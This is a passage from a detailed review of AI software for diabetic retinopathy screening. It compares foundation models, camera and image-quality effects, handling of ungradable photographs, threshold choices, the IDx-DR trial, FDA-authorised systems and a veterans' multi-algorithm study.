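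| Pretrained network | What it learned from | AUC on APTOS | AUC on Messidor-2 | QWK on Messidor-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RETFound | Retinal images | 0.984 | 0.697 | 0.331 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Everyday photographs | 0.981 | 0.745 | 0.360 |
| MedSigLIP | Medical images paired with text | 0.985 | 0.915 | 0.719 |

RETFound, MedSigLIP and a small network pretrained on everyday photographs performed almost equally on APTOS. On Messidor-2, RETFound had a lower AUC than the small network, and MedSigLIP did far better than both. Training with text may have helped MedSigLIP, since a description such as "haemorrhages" applies whichever camera took the photograph. But MedSigLIP also received photographs with four times as many pixels as the other two, which helps with small lesions, and Google has not fully disclosed the model's training data.

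Fixing the weights puts RETFound at a disadvantage, because features that help to fill in missing patches may need further training before a classifier can use them. The benchmark's researchers note that RETFound reached an AUC of 0.822 on Messidor-2 when its developers trained all its weights on APTOS. This is much closer to MedSigLIP's result with fixed weights, but still lower.

Results on a single dataset also show little advantage for retinal pretraining. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025) compared RETFound models with compact general networks on four retinal imaging tasks. According to a summary by the medical news site ReachMD, a newer RETFound version reached 71% accuracy in grading retinopathy on a five-grade scale, while a much smaller general network reached 70%. The small network performed best on the other three tasks. Some form of pretraining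 added 5 to 18 percentage points over training from scratch. The comparison did not test the models on photographs from unseen sites.

Newer models mostly aim to use less computing or have a wider scope. *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data* describes a model that needed about 400 times less computing than its predecessor, and compares it with other retinal models on six datasets from several continents, including IDRiD and Messidor-2. Its developers split Messidor-2 into the same training and test photographs as the RETFound team, so that result measures performance within the dataset. M-IDoL, from Liu and colleagues, trained on 1.15 million medical images of five kinds, and its developers report that it beat 20 other foundation models across 21 tasks. Even a model that adapts well to new tasks can fail on photographs from a hospital it has not adapted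 to.

### General multimodal models

General multimodal models, which accept both pictures and text, are not specially trained to grade retinas, so almost any test of them resembles a test on a left-out dataset. Hunt and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.83 for GPT-4o on Messidor-2, which lies between the scores of the APTOS-trained systems built on RETFound (0.697) and MedSigLIP (0.915). The comparison is loose because Hunt and colleagues used the Iowa labels for whole patients, while the benchmark used the adjudicated grades for single photographs. General models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, so its score does not show what current models can do.

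Thresholds are also harder to adjust with general models than with dedicated graders. A dedicated grader outputs a score that a clinic can recalibrate with local photographs, while a general model that outputs only "moderate retinopathy" gives the clinic nothing to adjust. The clinic would have to ask for a probability, check it against its own graded cases, and repeat the check whenever the provider replaces the model. Those cases should be unpublished, so that the model cannot have trained on them.

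## Changing the camera and the way the picture is taken

When a network does worse on a new dataset, the camera has usually changed, but so have the patients and often the graders. Researchers can measure the camera's effect by photographing the same eyes with two cameras, or by altering one property of stored photographs. They also have to count the people whose photographs are too poor to grade, because the number of such people depends heavily on the camera and on whether staff dilate the pupils.

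### How a camera can hide or imitate a lesion

A desktop camera usually covers 45 degrees of the retina. Staff can carry a handheld camera to a village clinic, and some models attach the optics to a smartphone. Two of the portable cameras described below cover 50 degrees, but portable cameras often have smaller sensors and are harder to hold steady.

| Property | How it can hide a lesion | How it can imitate one |
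|---|---|---|
| Field of view | The lesion lies outside the frame | A different framing can bring in dust or shadows near the edge |
| Sharpness and file compression | A microaneurysm blurs into the background | Compression may leave specks that look like small lesions |
| Colour and contrast | A haemorrhage blends into a dark retina | Clumps of pigment look like haemorrhages |
| Flash and pupil size | Too little light enters and parts of the picture stay dark | Reflections look like exudates or swelling |

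In *Technical and imaging factors influencing performance of deep learning systems*, Yip, Lim and colleagues (2020) changed some of these properties one at a time, using photographs from Singapore's screening programme. The AUC for referable DR fell from 0.936 to 0.908 when the network received only the macula-centred photograph of each eye instead of two photographs. In one eye, the single photograph probably missed the part of the retina that contained the important lesions.

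Shrinking the image files from 350 to 250 kilobytes lowered sensitivity from 90.5% to 83.5% and specificity from 91.9% to 88.8%. At 150 kilobytes, sensitivity was again 90.5%, but specificity was only 72.4%. At the same threshold, moderate compression mostly made the network miss more disease, while heavy compression made it produce more false positives.

A cloudy lens has a similar effect to a bad camera. Yip's team measured an AUC of 0.918 in eyes with an artificial lens after cataract surgery and 0.833 in eyes with their natural lens, though the two groups were different people.

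Undilated photography depends on pupil size. The cameras in a Thai study by Srinivasan, Surya and colleagues (2022), *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras on the Performance*, need a pupil about 3.5 to 4 millimetres wide. The flash narrows the pupil, so the next picture may be darker. In northern India, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, had patients sit in a darkened room for at least two minutes before the photograph. At first, poorly controlled lighting and an unreliable power supply made 26% of the pictures ungradable. After the team set up dark rooms and improved the seating and equipment, 95.6% were gradable.

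Yip's team concluded from earlier work that dilation does not significantly improve a network's performance. Part of their evidence was Google's 2016 test, in which sensitivity was 89.6% on dilated eyes and 90.9% on undilated ones. That comparison covered about 8,770 photographs, nearly all of the fully gradable ones, and excluded any that were not fully gradable. It therefore shows that the network grades clear undilated photographs as well as clear dilated ones, but it does not measure how many undilated photographs are clear.

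### The same eyes on two cameras

Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI-based diabetic retinopathy diagnosis through universal cross-camera image adaptation*, photographed 367 patients at an Aravind hospital in southern India with a portable Optain camera and a desktop Topcon, without dilating the pupils. Retina specialists graded the pictures. The grading network had been trained on more than 200,000 EyePACS photographs.

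The team also tried redrawing every photograph in one common style before grading it. A second network, SCR-Net, separates fine detail, such as the edges of vessels, from overall colour and lighting. It then rebuilds the picture around that detail in the style of the photographs it was trained on, about 20,000 images from desktop cameras. It needs no example pictures from the new camera, so a clinic could in principle use it with any camera.

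| Training photographs | Test photographs | Accuracy, portable camera | Accuracy, desktop camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| Restyled | Restyled | 69.7% | 78.2% |
| Original and restyled | Restyled | 79.2% | 79.1% |

With the original photographs, results from the two cameras differed by only about two percentage points. The network's main error with the portable camera was grading healthy eyes as having moderate disease, and the third set-up reduced these errors. Training on restyled photographs alone made the portable camera's results worse. The researchers attribute this to a lack of variety in the training pictures.

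The gain from 75.9% to 79.2% is about 18 more correct grades among 555 photographs, and the confidence intervals overlap. The team did not test the mixed-training network on original photographs, so the gain may come from the more varied training rather than from restyling the patients' pictures. The team's affiliations include Optain Health, which makes the portable camera.

The camera effect may also be larger than two points. The comparison includes only the 555 of 732 pairs of photographs that were gradable on both cameras. It leaves out the other 24%, including every eye that was gradable on only one camera.

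### When the camera and the patients change together

Mwavu, Kaggwa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Generalisability of Convolutional Neural Networks for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, trained several networks on BRSET, a Brazilian dataset, and tested them on MoDRIA, a dataset from sub-Saharan Africa. The best network had an AUC of 0.989 on the Brazilian photographs, but AUCs on the African ones ranged from 0.514 to 0.610, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

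One network still classified 88% of the African photographs correctly, probably because most of them showed no referable disease. The highest sensitivity of any network was 59%. With AUCs this low, moving the threshold would not help.

Mwavu's team attributes the collapse to differences in both population and imaging, but the study cannot separate their effects because the two datasets share no patients or cameras. Testing on a distant population does not always cause such a drop. Yip's team cites a network trained in Singapore that had an AUC of 0.973 on photographs from Zambia.

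Some reassuring results have the same problem. Yip's team says the camera doesn't matter, citing a study in which AUC ranged from 0.929 to 0.964 across four makes of camera. But each make was used in a different study population, in Beijing, Hong Kong or Guangdong, so an easier group of patients could have offset a worse camera.

Kemp, Bascaran and colleagues (2023) tested the Medios software in Dominica on photographs of 587 people from a mobile clinic (*Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*). A trained grader dilated their pupils, photographed their retinas with a smartphone camera and graded the pictures. Compared with this grader, and excluding people with two ungradable eyes, the software had a sensitivity of 81.4% and a specificity of 91.5% for referable DR. Indian studies of the same software and type of camera had found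 a sensitivity of 93%, so the phone cannot explain the difference. The patients, the photographer and the grading were all different in Dominica.

The choice of grader had a large effect in Dominica. Graders from the English screening programme, who read the pictures remotely, found referable disease in 26% of the people whose pictures they could grade, compared with 40% for the local grader. When the software was judged against their grades instead of the local grader's, its specificity fell to 83.7%, and the share of its positive results that were correct fell from 87% to 64%.

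Training on photographs from the intended type of camera avoids much of the problem. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* describes a network trained on handheld photographs of undilated eyes from 20 sites across India. In cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the same dataset for testing, it had an AUC of 0.99 with two photographs per eye and 0.98 with only the macula-centred photograph. This is an internal test, but it shows that such photographs contain enough information for accurate grading.

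### Many systems on one camera

Duggal's team invited five companies to grade photographs taken with a low-cost camera and without dilating drops. One company declined. The team excluded another company's system, which had US regulatory approval, because its specificity was low in an early analysis. The remaining three systems graded photographs of 500 eyes from 250 people, and their results were compared with one ophthalmologist's decision on whether any DR was present.

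Sensitivity ranged from 60% to 98% and specificity from 14% to 96%. The system with the highest sensitivity flagged 446 of the 500 eyes, though the ophthalmologist found retinopathy in only 133. The system that the team chose for clinical use had a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 96%.

The company then retrained this system for four months before the team used it on 343 patients at a community health centre. Duggal and colleagues report that sensitivity for any DR rose to 99.6% while specificity fell to 64.7%, but these two figures are almost certainly swapped. The software flagged 124 eyes and the graders found disease in 189, so it cannot have caught more than 66% of the diseased eyes. The published positive and negative predictive values, 87.4% and 98.3%, also match the counts only if they are swapped. Retraining therefore probably did not improve the detection of retinopathy.

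The software also gave a result for 46 of the 50 eyes that the human graders called ungradable, including all 21 with cataract.

*Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening* (Kubin, Huhtinen and colleagues, 2024), a larger comparison in Finland, found a similar spread among 21 systems run on handheld photographs of 156 people. Sensitivity for referable DR ranged from 13% to 97%, specificity from 20% to 100%, and the share of people without a result from 0% to 28%. Each company set its own threshold. The five best systems averaged 84% sensitivity and 91% specificity, so the camera was good enough for some software but not all. Neither study tested the systems on a second camera, so a system that did badly might have done badly on any photographs.

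### Undilated photographs in a German clinic

Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, tested two commercial systems at a diabetes centre in north-eastern Germany. All 1,716 patients had undilated photographs taken or attempted, and an ophthalmologist then examined their dilated eyes within a week. This examination was the reference standard, so the team knew which patients had disease even when photography failed.

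Staff could not photograph 98 people (5.7%). IDx-DR needs four photographs per person, and another 35 people had an incomplete set. It rejected the photographs of 438 more (25.5%) for poor quality, which left 1,145 people with a result. An ophthalmologist could grade 1,217 people from the same photographs, so IDx-DR was only slightly stricter than a human reader.

Among the 1,145 people with a result, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 90.2% and a specificity of 83.0% for more-than-mild DR. The table scales the study's counts to 1,000 patients.

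| Per 1,000 patients | More-than-mild DR | No DR or mild DR | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 96 | 96 | 192 |
| Passed | 10 | 465 | 475 |
| No result | 76 | 257 | 333 |
| Total | 182 | 818 | 1,000 |

The system's accuracy on the same patients depends on how the 333 people without a result are counted. These percentages come from the unrounded counts.

| Treatment of people without a result | Sensitivity | Specificity |
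|---|---|---|
| Left out | 90% | 83% |
| Counted as errors | 53% | 57% |
| Referred to an ophthalmologist | 94% | 57% |

Many studies report only the first row. The second row shows how often the software gave the right answer. The third is closest to what patients would experience if the clinic referred everyone without a result. That clinic would miss few people with more-than-mild disease, but it would send about 525 of every 1,000 patients to an ophthalmologist, and only about a third of those would have it.

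Leaving people out also changes the mix of patients. Disease was more common among those without a result (23%) than among those with one (16%). By the study's percentages, 56 of the 134 people with severe disease had no result from IDx-DR. Similarly, in EyePACS, experts rejected more than half of the photographs of proliferative eyes.

Some software grades every picture, which hides how many are too poor to grade. In Dominica, Medios gave a result for all 52 people whose eyes the grader could not grade, and reported no signs of referable disease in 20 of them. When Kemp's team counted these 52 people as needing referral, sensitivity fell from 81.4% to 77.5%. Medios normally prompts staff to retake a poor picture, but the team ran it only after the clinics had finished, so staff did not get these prompts.

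An Australian evaluation, *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, also tested how much the people whom human graders could not grade affect the results. Sensitivity was 96.9% and specificity 87.7% for the 203 of 236 people whom they could grade. Depending on what is assumed about the other 33, sensitivity could be as low as 85.9% or specificity as low as 76.1%.

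### What resetting the threshold gained and cost

The second system in the German study, RetCAD, gives each eye a score from 0 to 5, and its maker treats scores above 2 as moderate disease or worse. RetCAD scores even photographs that it marks as too poor in quality, and it accepts incomplete sets of photographs, so 1,618 people had a result. At the maker's threshold, it missed 13 people with severe disease.

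Poschkamp's team then looked for a better threshold. They found that a threshold of 1.02 maximized the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, but they recommended a much lower threshold of 0.1 to catch more disease.

| | IDx-DR | RetCAD, above 2 | RetCAD, above 1.02 | RetCAD, above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, people with a result | 90.2% | 70.4% | 86.9% | 93.6% |
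| Specificity, people with a result | 83.0% | 93.9% | 82.7% | 69.1% |
| Sensitivity, all 1,716 people | 52.7% | 60.1% | 74.1% | 79.9% |
| People with severe DR missed | 2 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| People sent to an ophthalmologist | 900 | 369 | 564 | 766 |

The last two rows are calculated as if the clinic refers everyone without a result. Lowering the threshold from 2 to 0.1 added 397 referrals to an ophthalmologist, more than doubling the total. About 62 of these additional people had more-than-mild disease and 335 did not, so the clinic would examine five or six people without it for each extra case.

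For a clinic that otherwise examines all 1,716 people, this is still a saving of 55%. RetCAD also led to 134 fewer referrals than IDx-DR while missing about as many people, mainly because it gave a result for many more people. This count uses RetCAD's scores for the 120 people with at least one photograph that it marked as too poor in quality. A clinic that followed the maker's advice to refer those people would save less.

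The team chose the new threshold and measured its accuracy on the same patients, so the result probably looks somewhat better than it would on new ones. This bias is probably small, because they fitted only one number using more than 1,600 people. The larger uncertainty is whether 0.1 would suit another clinic. Two thirds of the eyes scored 0.1 or less, so many patients have scores close to the cutoff, and a small shift in scores from a different camera could change many referrals. The researchers warn that other populations may need other thresholds, and recommend setting the threshold once, on a representative sample, before routine use.

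### How many photographs the reassuring studies left out

Several tests have found nearly uniform performance across cameras. *Cross-Camera External Validation for Artificial Intelligence Software in Diagnosis of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Tsai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) involved the Taiwanese developers of VeriSee DR. *Comparative Analysis of AI and Ophthalmologist Grading in Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (Aduriz-Lorenzo, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2026) involved the makers of another system, DRISTi. *Head to head comparison of diagnostic performance of three non-mydriatic cameras* (Doğan, Bilgin and colleagues, 2024) used three cameras on the same group of patients in Turkey. The table compares these with the Thai study, which covered eight cameras, and all its figures are for moderate or worse disease.

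| Study | Sensitivity across cameras | Specificity across cameras | What the accuracy figures leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues | 89.4–95.7% | 89.3–94.2% | All photographs that one ophthalmologist called ungradable, number not given |
| Aduriz-Lorenzo and colleagues | 93.2–100% | 86.2–100% | Blurred, dark or incomplete photographs, number not given, then 21 of the remaining 760 |
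| Doğan and colleagues | 90.5–95.7% | 95.9–97.2% | People with cataract or other clouding that could affect the picture |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | 89.7–98.7% | 93.3–98.2% | 4,057 of 19,408 photographs (20.9%), reported separately |

Tsai's team reports that VeriSee DR could grade 100% of the photographs, but an ophthalmologist had already removed the ungradable ones. For any DR, specificity was only 57% to 74%, depending on the camera. The team suggests that the software may have read small camera artefacts as microaneurysms.

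DRISTi's results are also less uniform than its developers conclude. The software wrongly flagged about 14% of the healthy or mildly diseased eyes photographed with the Topcon but none of those photographed with the CrystalVue. The sample sizes for the four cameras add up to 760, although the analysis supposedly excluded 21 of those photographs.

Doğan's team describes its cameras as working without pupil dilation, but nurses used dilating drops if five attempts failed to produce a good picture. Up to 526 people needed drops for the Topcon camera. The software had also been trained on photographs from the same three camera models at the same hospital. *Assessment of Correlation Between Diabetic Retinopathy and Metabolic Biomarkers Using Artificial Intelligence* reports the same results and adds that the software could grade 100% of patients with the two desktop cameras and 96.6% with the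 handheld one. Those rates apply to a clinic that has drops available and excludes people with cataract.

The Thai study is more informative because Srinivasan's team counted the ungradable photographs for each camera. The oldest type, with a 2-megapixel sensor, had 43%, and a 12-megapixel model had 6%. Resolution does not explain all of the difference, since a 16-megapixel camera had 28%. The patients also differed between cameras, and those with ungradable photographs were on average eight years older than the others. The network was accurate on clear pictures from every camera, but a clinic's choice of camera could greatly affect how many people had no usable picture.

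Accuracy can differ even between the usual desktop cameras. *Validation of artificial intelligence algorithm LuxIA for screening of diabetic retinopathy* (Abreu-Gonzalez, Susanna-González and colleagues, 2025) reports a lower sensitivity on photographs from a Zeiss camera (83.3%) than on photographs from a Topcon.

### What two reviews attribute to cameras, drops and quality control

In 2024, Joseph, who also led the two-camera study, published a review with colleagues that pooled 34 real-world studies. According to Chen and Chen (2026), in *From validation to public health impact*, the pooled sensitivity was 94% and the specificity 89% on gradable photographs. Camera type and country income level explained part of the variation between studies, but they are hard to separate because poorer countries are more likely to use cheap portable cameras.

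Because these figures cover only gradable photographs, they can overstate the share of cases that the software will detect in a screening programme. If 20% of people have no usable photograph and disease is equally common among them, software with a sensitivity of 94% will detect only about 75% of all cases. The programme will find the cases among people without a usable photograph only if it examines them another way.

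Ran, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world prospective validation and economic evaluation of deep learning-based diabetic retinopathy detection*, pooled 47 prospective studies and found an AUC of 0.959 for referable DR. Dilation and image quality control significantly affected performance, as did region, clinical pathway, sample size, grading criteria, reference standard and network design. They do not list camera model among the significant factors, perhaps because dilation and quality control account for much of the camera's effect on the image.

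Many factors vary together across the 47 studies, so nobody can reliably estimate how much of the differences each one explains. "Quality control" can also mean either that staff retake a poor photograph while the patient is still in the chair, which gives more people a correct result, or that researchers delete it afterwards, which improves only the reported accuracy.

Chen and Chen argue that programmes should report how many people have ungradable photographs, broken down by site, camera and age, and say whether those people get a repeat photograph, drops or a referral. Older people and those with cataract are most likely to need this follow-up, and some of them already have poor access to eye care.

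## Two tests in the United States: the IDx-DR trial and the veterans study

IDx-DR gave no result for a third of the patients at the German diabetes centre, where staff did not use dilating drops. In an earlier American trial, staff could retake poor photographs and dilate the pupils if that failed, and the system gave no result for only 4% of people. It had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% for more-than-mild DR. The trial led in 2018 to the first US authorisation of an AI system that makes a diagnosis without a doctor reading the images.

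Three years later, Lee and colleagues (2021) ran seven commercial algorithms on stored photographs of American veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%.

### Ten primary care sites and novice photographers

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy at ten American primary care sites between January and July 2017. They excluded people with lasting vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, and anyone who had undergone retinal surgery, laser treatment or eye injections.

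Retinopathy that needs referral is uncommon in such a group, so the team deliberately recruited people at higher risk, a practice called enrichment. Partway through the trial, a statistician who could not see the software's results told the sites to look for people with poorly controlled blood sugar. The final analysis included 819 people, 319 of them from this higher-risk group. More-than-mild DR was present in 101 of the 319 (32%), compared with 97 of the other 500 (19%).

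Existing staff at each site, who had never photographed eyes before, took the pictures after four hours of training. They used a Topcon NW400 camera to take two 45-degree pictures of each eye, and the software checked the quality within seconds. After three failed attempts, they dilated the pupils with drops and could try three more times. About 65% of people had usable pictures at the first attempt, and 24% needed drops.

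IDx-DR contains separate detectors, most of them neural networks, for microaneurysms, haemorrhages, exudates and other lesions. Another algorithm combines their outputs into a single decision for the patient. IDx, which makes the system, paid for the trial. To limit its influence, a contractor locked the software beforehand and kept IDx from seeing the images and results until the trial ended.

### A reference standard that saw more than the software

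At the same visit, a certified photographer dilated each person's pupils and took a second set of pictures with a different camera. This set had four stereoscopic pairs per eye, which together covered more than twice as much of the retina as the pictures given to the software. The photographer also took an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which measures the thickness of the retina.

Three readers at a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs on the ETDRS scale, and the majority grade was used. A person had more-than-mild DR if the worse eye was at ETDRS level 35 or higher, or had clinically significant macular oedema. A person whose only haemorrhages were outside the software's two photographs still counted as a case, so a negative result from the software counted as a miss.

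This helps explain why sensitivity was about ten percentage points lower than the 96.8% that Abràmoff and Lou measured for a nearly identical system on Messidor-2. The Messidor-2 specialists graded the same flat pictures as the software. Abràmoff and colleagues had expected a drop, and also attribute it to the novice photographers and to recruiting patients prospectively.

### What the trial found

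| Measure | Count | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, more-than-mild DR | 173 of 198 | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity, more-than-mild DR | 556 of 621 | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |
| Sensitivity, vision-threatening DR on photographs | 37 of 38 | 97.4% (86.2–99.9%) |
| Sensitivity, vision-threatening DR on photographs or scans | 47 of 51 | 92.2% (81.1–97.8%) |

The percentages in the top two rows come from a statistical model, so they differ slightly from those calculated from the raw counts (87.4% and 89.5%). The model corrected specificity for enrichment, but not sensitivity. If the people recruited for poor blood sugar control had more obvious disease than other patients, the sensitivity may be slightly too high for an ordinary clinic, although the team found no significant link between blood sugar and sensitivity.

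After discussions with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, the team had set targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Both estimates exceeded these targets, but the formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, so the true value could still be below 85%.

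The software flagged everyone at ETDRS level 43 or higher, including all 16 people with proliferative disease. At least 24 of the 25 people it missed were therefore at level 35, with no significant oedema visible on the photographs. Graders in England would ask most people like this to come back in a year. But IDx-DR gives the same "more than mild" result for moderate and proliferative disease, so the doctor can't tell from the result who needs an urgent appointment.

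OCT scans showed swelling at the centre of the macula in 19 people. The Wisconsin readers recognised it in only six of them from the stereoscopic photographs. The software flagged 16 of the 19, probably because most also had retinopathy that it could detect.

Of the 238 people the software flagged, 173 (73%) had more-than-mild DR. The trial's enriched mix of patients raised that share. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be about 69% among people recruited without enrichment, and about 56% in a clinic where 12% of patients have the disease at that level.

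Ophthalmologists did not take part in the comparison. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the ETDRS standard. Those studies had different patients, so they suggest only that a routine eye examination also misses many cases. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as guidelines recommend. For the rest, the alternative to the software may be no examination.

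### How the trial counted failed images

The main results leave out 73 of the 892 people who completed the procedures. The reading centre had no completed grade for 40 of them, and IDx-DR rejected the photographs of the other 33. The reading centre graded those 33 and found more-than-mild DR in ten. The table shows how the raw accuracy depends on how these 33 people are counted.

| Treatment of people whose photographs IDx-DR rejected | Sensitivity | Specificity |
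|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the main analysis | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| Counted as errors | 83.2% | 86.3% |
| Referred to an eye specialist | 88.0% | 86.3% |

The differences are much smaller than in Germany because few people lacked a result. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case in which the software was wrong about all 40 people without a reading centre grade. In that case, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, below the target but above the 75% that the test had to rule out.

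The missing participants differed from those analysed. Nearly half (48%) had a cloudy lens or one that the readers could not assess, compared with 10% of those analysed. Black participants made up 47% of the missing group and 28% of the analysed group. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but a simple comparison of these two counts suggests that chance would produce a difference this large only about once in a thousand trials. The published counts combine the two reasons for exclusion, so the software's rejections may not be the cause of these differences.

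### What the 2018 authorisation allows

The FDA authorised IDx-DR on 11 April 2018 through its De Novo route, which is for devices with no existing equivalent. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* includes a copy of the agency's summary. The authorisation lets health care providers use the system to detect more-than-mild DR in adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. It specifies one camera, the Topcon NW400.

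According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, the doctor receives one of two results, either to refer the patient to an eye care professional or to screen again in 12 months. No clinician has to interpret the photographs. If the system gives no result, the FDA's instructions are to retest the patient immediately or refer them.

The FDA accepted the risk of missed cases partly because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so later screenings offer further chances to find it. Those screenings help if the disease has become more visible since the last test, but repeating the test soon afterwards would help little. In a separate study, IDx had operators photograph 24 people ten times each on two NW400 cameras, and for 23 of them the software's result was the same every time. If the software misses a faint haemorrhage once, it will probably miss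 it again until the retina changes.

The authorisation also excludes other eye diseases. In the trial, IDx-DR did not flag 6 of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. The FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* page for this type of device lists one adverse event report, from 2025, which involved glaucoma and raised eye pressure. The lack of other reports is weak evidence of safety, because patients may never learn that the software missed their disease.

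### The other authorised systems

Companies have since used a different route, 510(k), in which they show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Innolitics' *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device*, a copy of the FDA's list, lists eight authorisations for this type of device, issued to four companies, as of August 2026. Several were for new versions of the same product. The newest, for iPredict-DR, is dated 2 July 2026 in the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database.

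| System and company | First authorised | Cameras named | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share with more-than-mild DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, Digital Diagnostics (formerly IDx) | April 2018 | Topcon NW400 | 87.2% | 90.7% | 24% of people |
| EyeArt, Eyenuk | August 2020 | Canon CR-2 AF, Canon CR-2 Plus AF, Topcon NW400 | 94.4% | 91.1% | 22% of eyes |
| AEYE-DS, AEYE Health | November 2022 | Topcon NW400, Optomed Aurora | 92% and 93% | 94% and 89% | 12% of people |
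| iPredict-DR, iHealthScreen | July 2026 | iCare DRSPlus | 85.6% | 91.8% | 25% of people |

The accuracy figures come from the companies' trials and are for detecting more-than-mild DR. EyeArt's figures are for version 2.2.0 on the Topcon camera, with the sensitivity from the FDA (2023) file and the specificity from Healio (2023). AEYE-DS has two figures in each column because the FDA (2024) file covers two trials with the handheld Aurora camera.

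These percentages aren't enough to rank the products. Eyenuk counted results by eye instead of by person, and only 72 of the eyes it analysed on the Topcon camera had more-than-mild DR, so the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 88% to 99%. For each AEYE-DS trial, the interval runs from about 80% to 97%. All of these intervals overlap with the one for IDx-DR.

The AEYE-DS trials did not use enrichment, and only 68% and 53% of positive results were correct. The 53% is well below IDx-DR's 73%, although the specificities were similar. Most of the difference comes from the proportion of people with disease in each trial.

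iHealthScreen's trial followed a similar plan to the IDx-DR trial, as Innolitics' copy of the FDA summary shows. Staff photographed undilated eyes, and Wisconsin readers graded a separate, wider set of pictures. If the readers could not grade a person's pictures but the software gave a result, the analysis counted that person as having the disease. The summary's definitions place ETDRS level 20 both among the eyes with more-than-mild DR and among those without it, presumably by mistake. iHealthScreen claimed equivalence to IDx-DR by comparing results from separate trials, not by running both systems on the same patients.

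EyeArt is the only one of the four with a separate result for vision-threatening DR. It detected the condition in 30 of the 31 affected eyes photographed with the Topcon camera.

Each authorisation covers only the cameras it names, so to add another, a company must show the FDA that its software works with that camera. Eyenuk ran a new trial to add the Topcon camera to EyeArt. Digital Diagnostics has tested a version of its system that uses a handheld camera and only one photograph per eye at eight primary care sites (*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*). The company's latest authorisation on the FDA list dates from June 2022, before that trial began.

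### Seven algorithms on veterans' photographs

Lee and colleagues tested software on existing photographs from a health service, using 311,604 images of 23,724 veterans from the Veterans Affairs (VA) health systems in Seattle and Atlanta, according to their account in Retina Today. The VA runs a large screening programme in which primary care clinics photograph undilated eyes and trained readers grade the pictures remotely, according to Babić, Tomić and colleagues (2026), in *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*.

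Five companies supplied the seven algorithms. Lee's team compared the algorithms' results with the grades VA readers had given during routine care. The team followed the VA's rule and counted any retinopathy as referable, even a single microaneurysm.

| Measure against the routine VA grades | Lowest algorithm | Highest algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 51.0% | 85.9% |
| Specificity | 60.4% | 83.7% |
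| Positive predictive value | 36.5% | 50.8% |
| Negative predictive value | 82.7% | 93.7% |

The team also had a random sample of 7,379 images graded again by graders who did not know the earlier results, and an arbitrator settled disagreements. Against these new grades, the VA readers had a sensitivity of 82.2% and a specificity of 84.4%. Four of the seven algorithms were lower on both measures, though one of them came close, with 80.5% and 81.3%. Two algorithms had a higher sensitivity, 92.7%, but raised more false alarms than the readers. The seventh had a higher specificity (90.0%) but a lower sensitivity.

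Most of the algorithms were more sensitive when only moderate or worse disease counted. But one algorithm caught only 74.4% of the eyes with severe or worse disease, though a 2026 review in Retinal Physician gives that figure for proliferative disease alone. By either account, it missed about a quarter of the eyes that most needed treatment. IDx-DR missed none of the 16 people with proliferative disease in its own trial.

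Retina Today also cites an earlier English test by Tufail and colleagues on 20,258 patients, in which results also varied widely. Two systems had sensitivities of 85% and 94%, but false positive rates of 48% and 80%. A third classified every screening episode as diseased or ungradable, so it was useless despite its 100% sensitivity.

### Seattle and Atlanta

For every algorithm, negative results were more often correct in Atlanta and positive results were more often correct in Seattle. Positive predictive values ranged from 24.8% to 39.1% in Atlanta and from 42.0% to 62.9% in Seattle. Lee and colleagues suggest that differences in imaging protocols, disease prevalence and patient demographics all contributed. Protocols can differ, for example, in how readily staff use dilating drops.

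Prevalence alone could produce this pattern. Prevalence must lie between the share of patients with retinopathy among those the software passed and the share among those it flagged. If every algorithm graded the same patients, the published figures imply a prevalence between 9% and 25% in Atlanta and between 22% and 42% in Seattle.

Suppose 15% of patients in Atlanta and 30% in Seattle had retinopathy, and an algorithm had 75% sensitivity and 75% specificity in both cities.

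| | Atlanta | Seattle |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value, hypothetical algorithm | 35% | 56% |
| Published range | 24.8–39.1% | 42.0–62.9% |
| Negative predictive value, hypothetical algorithm | 94% | 88% |
| Published range | 90.7–98.1% | 77.6–90.7% |

The hypothetical algorithm is equally accurate in both cities, yet it falls within all four published ranges. The predictive values therefore don't show that the software worked better in either place. Comparing sensitivity and specificity by site would be a better test.

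### Why the two studies give such different pictures

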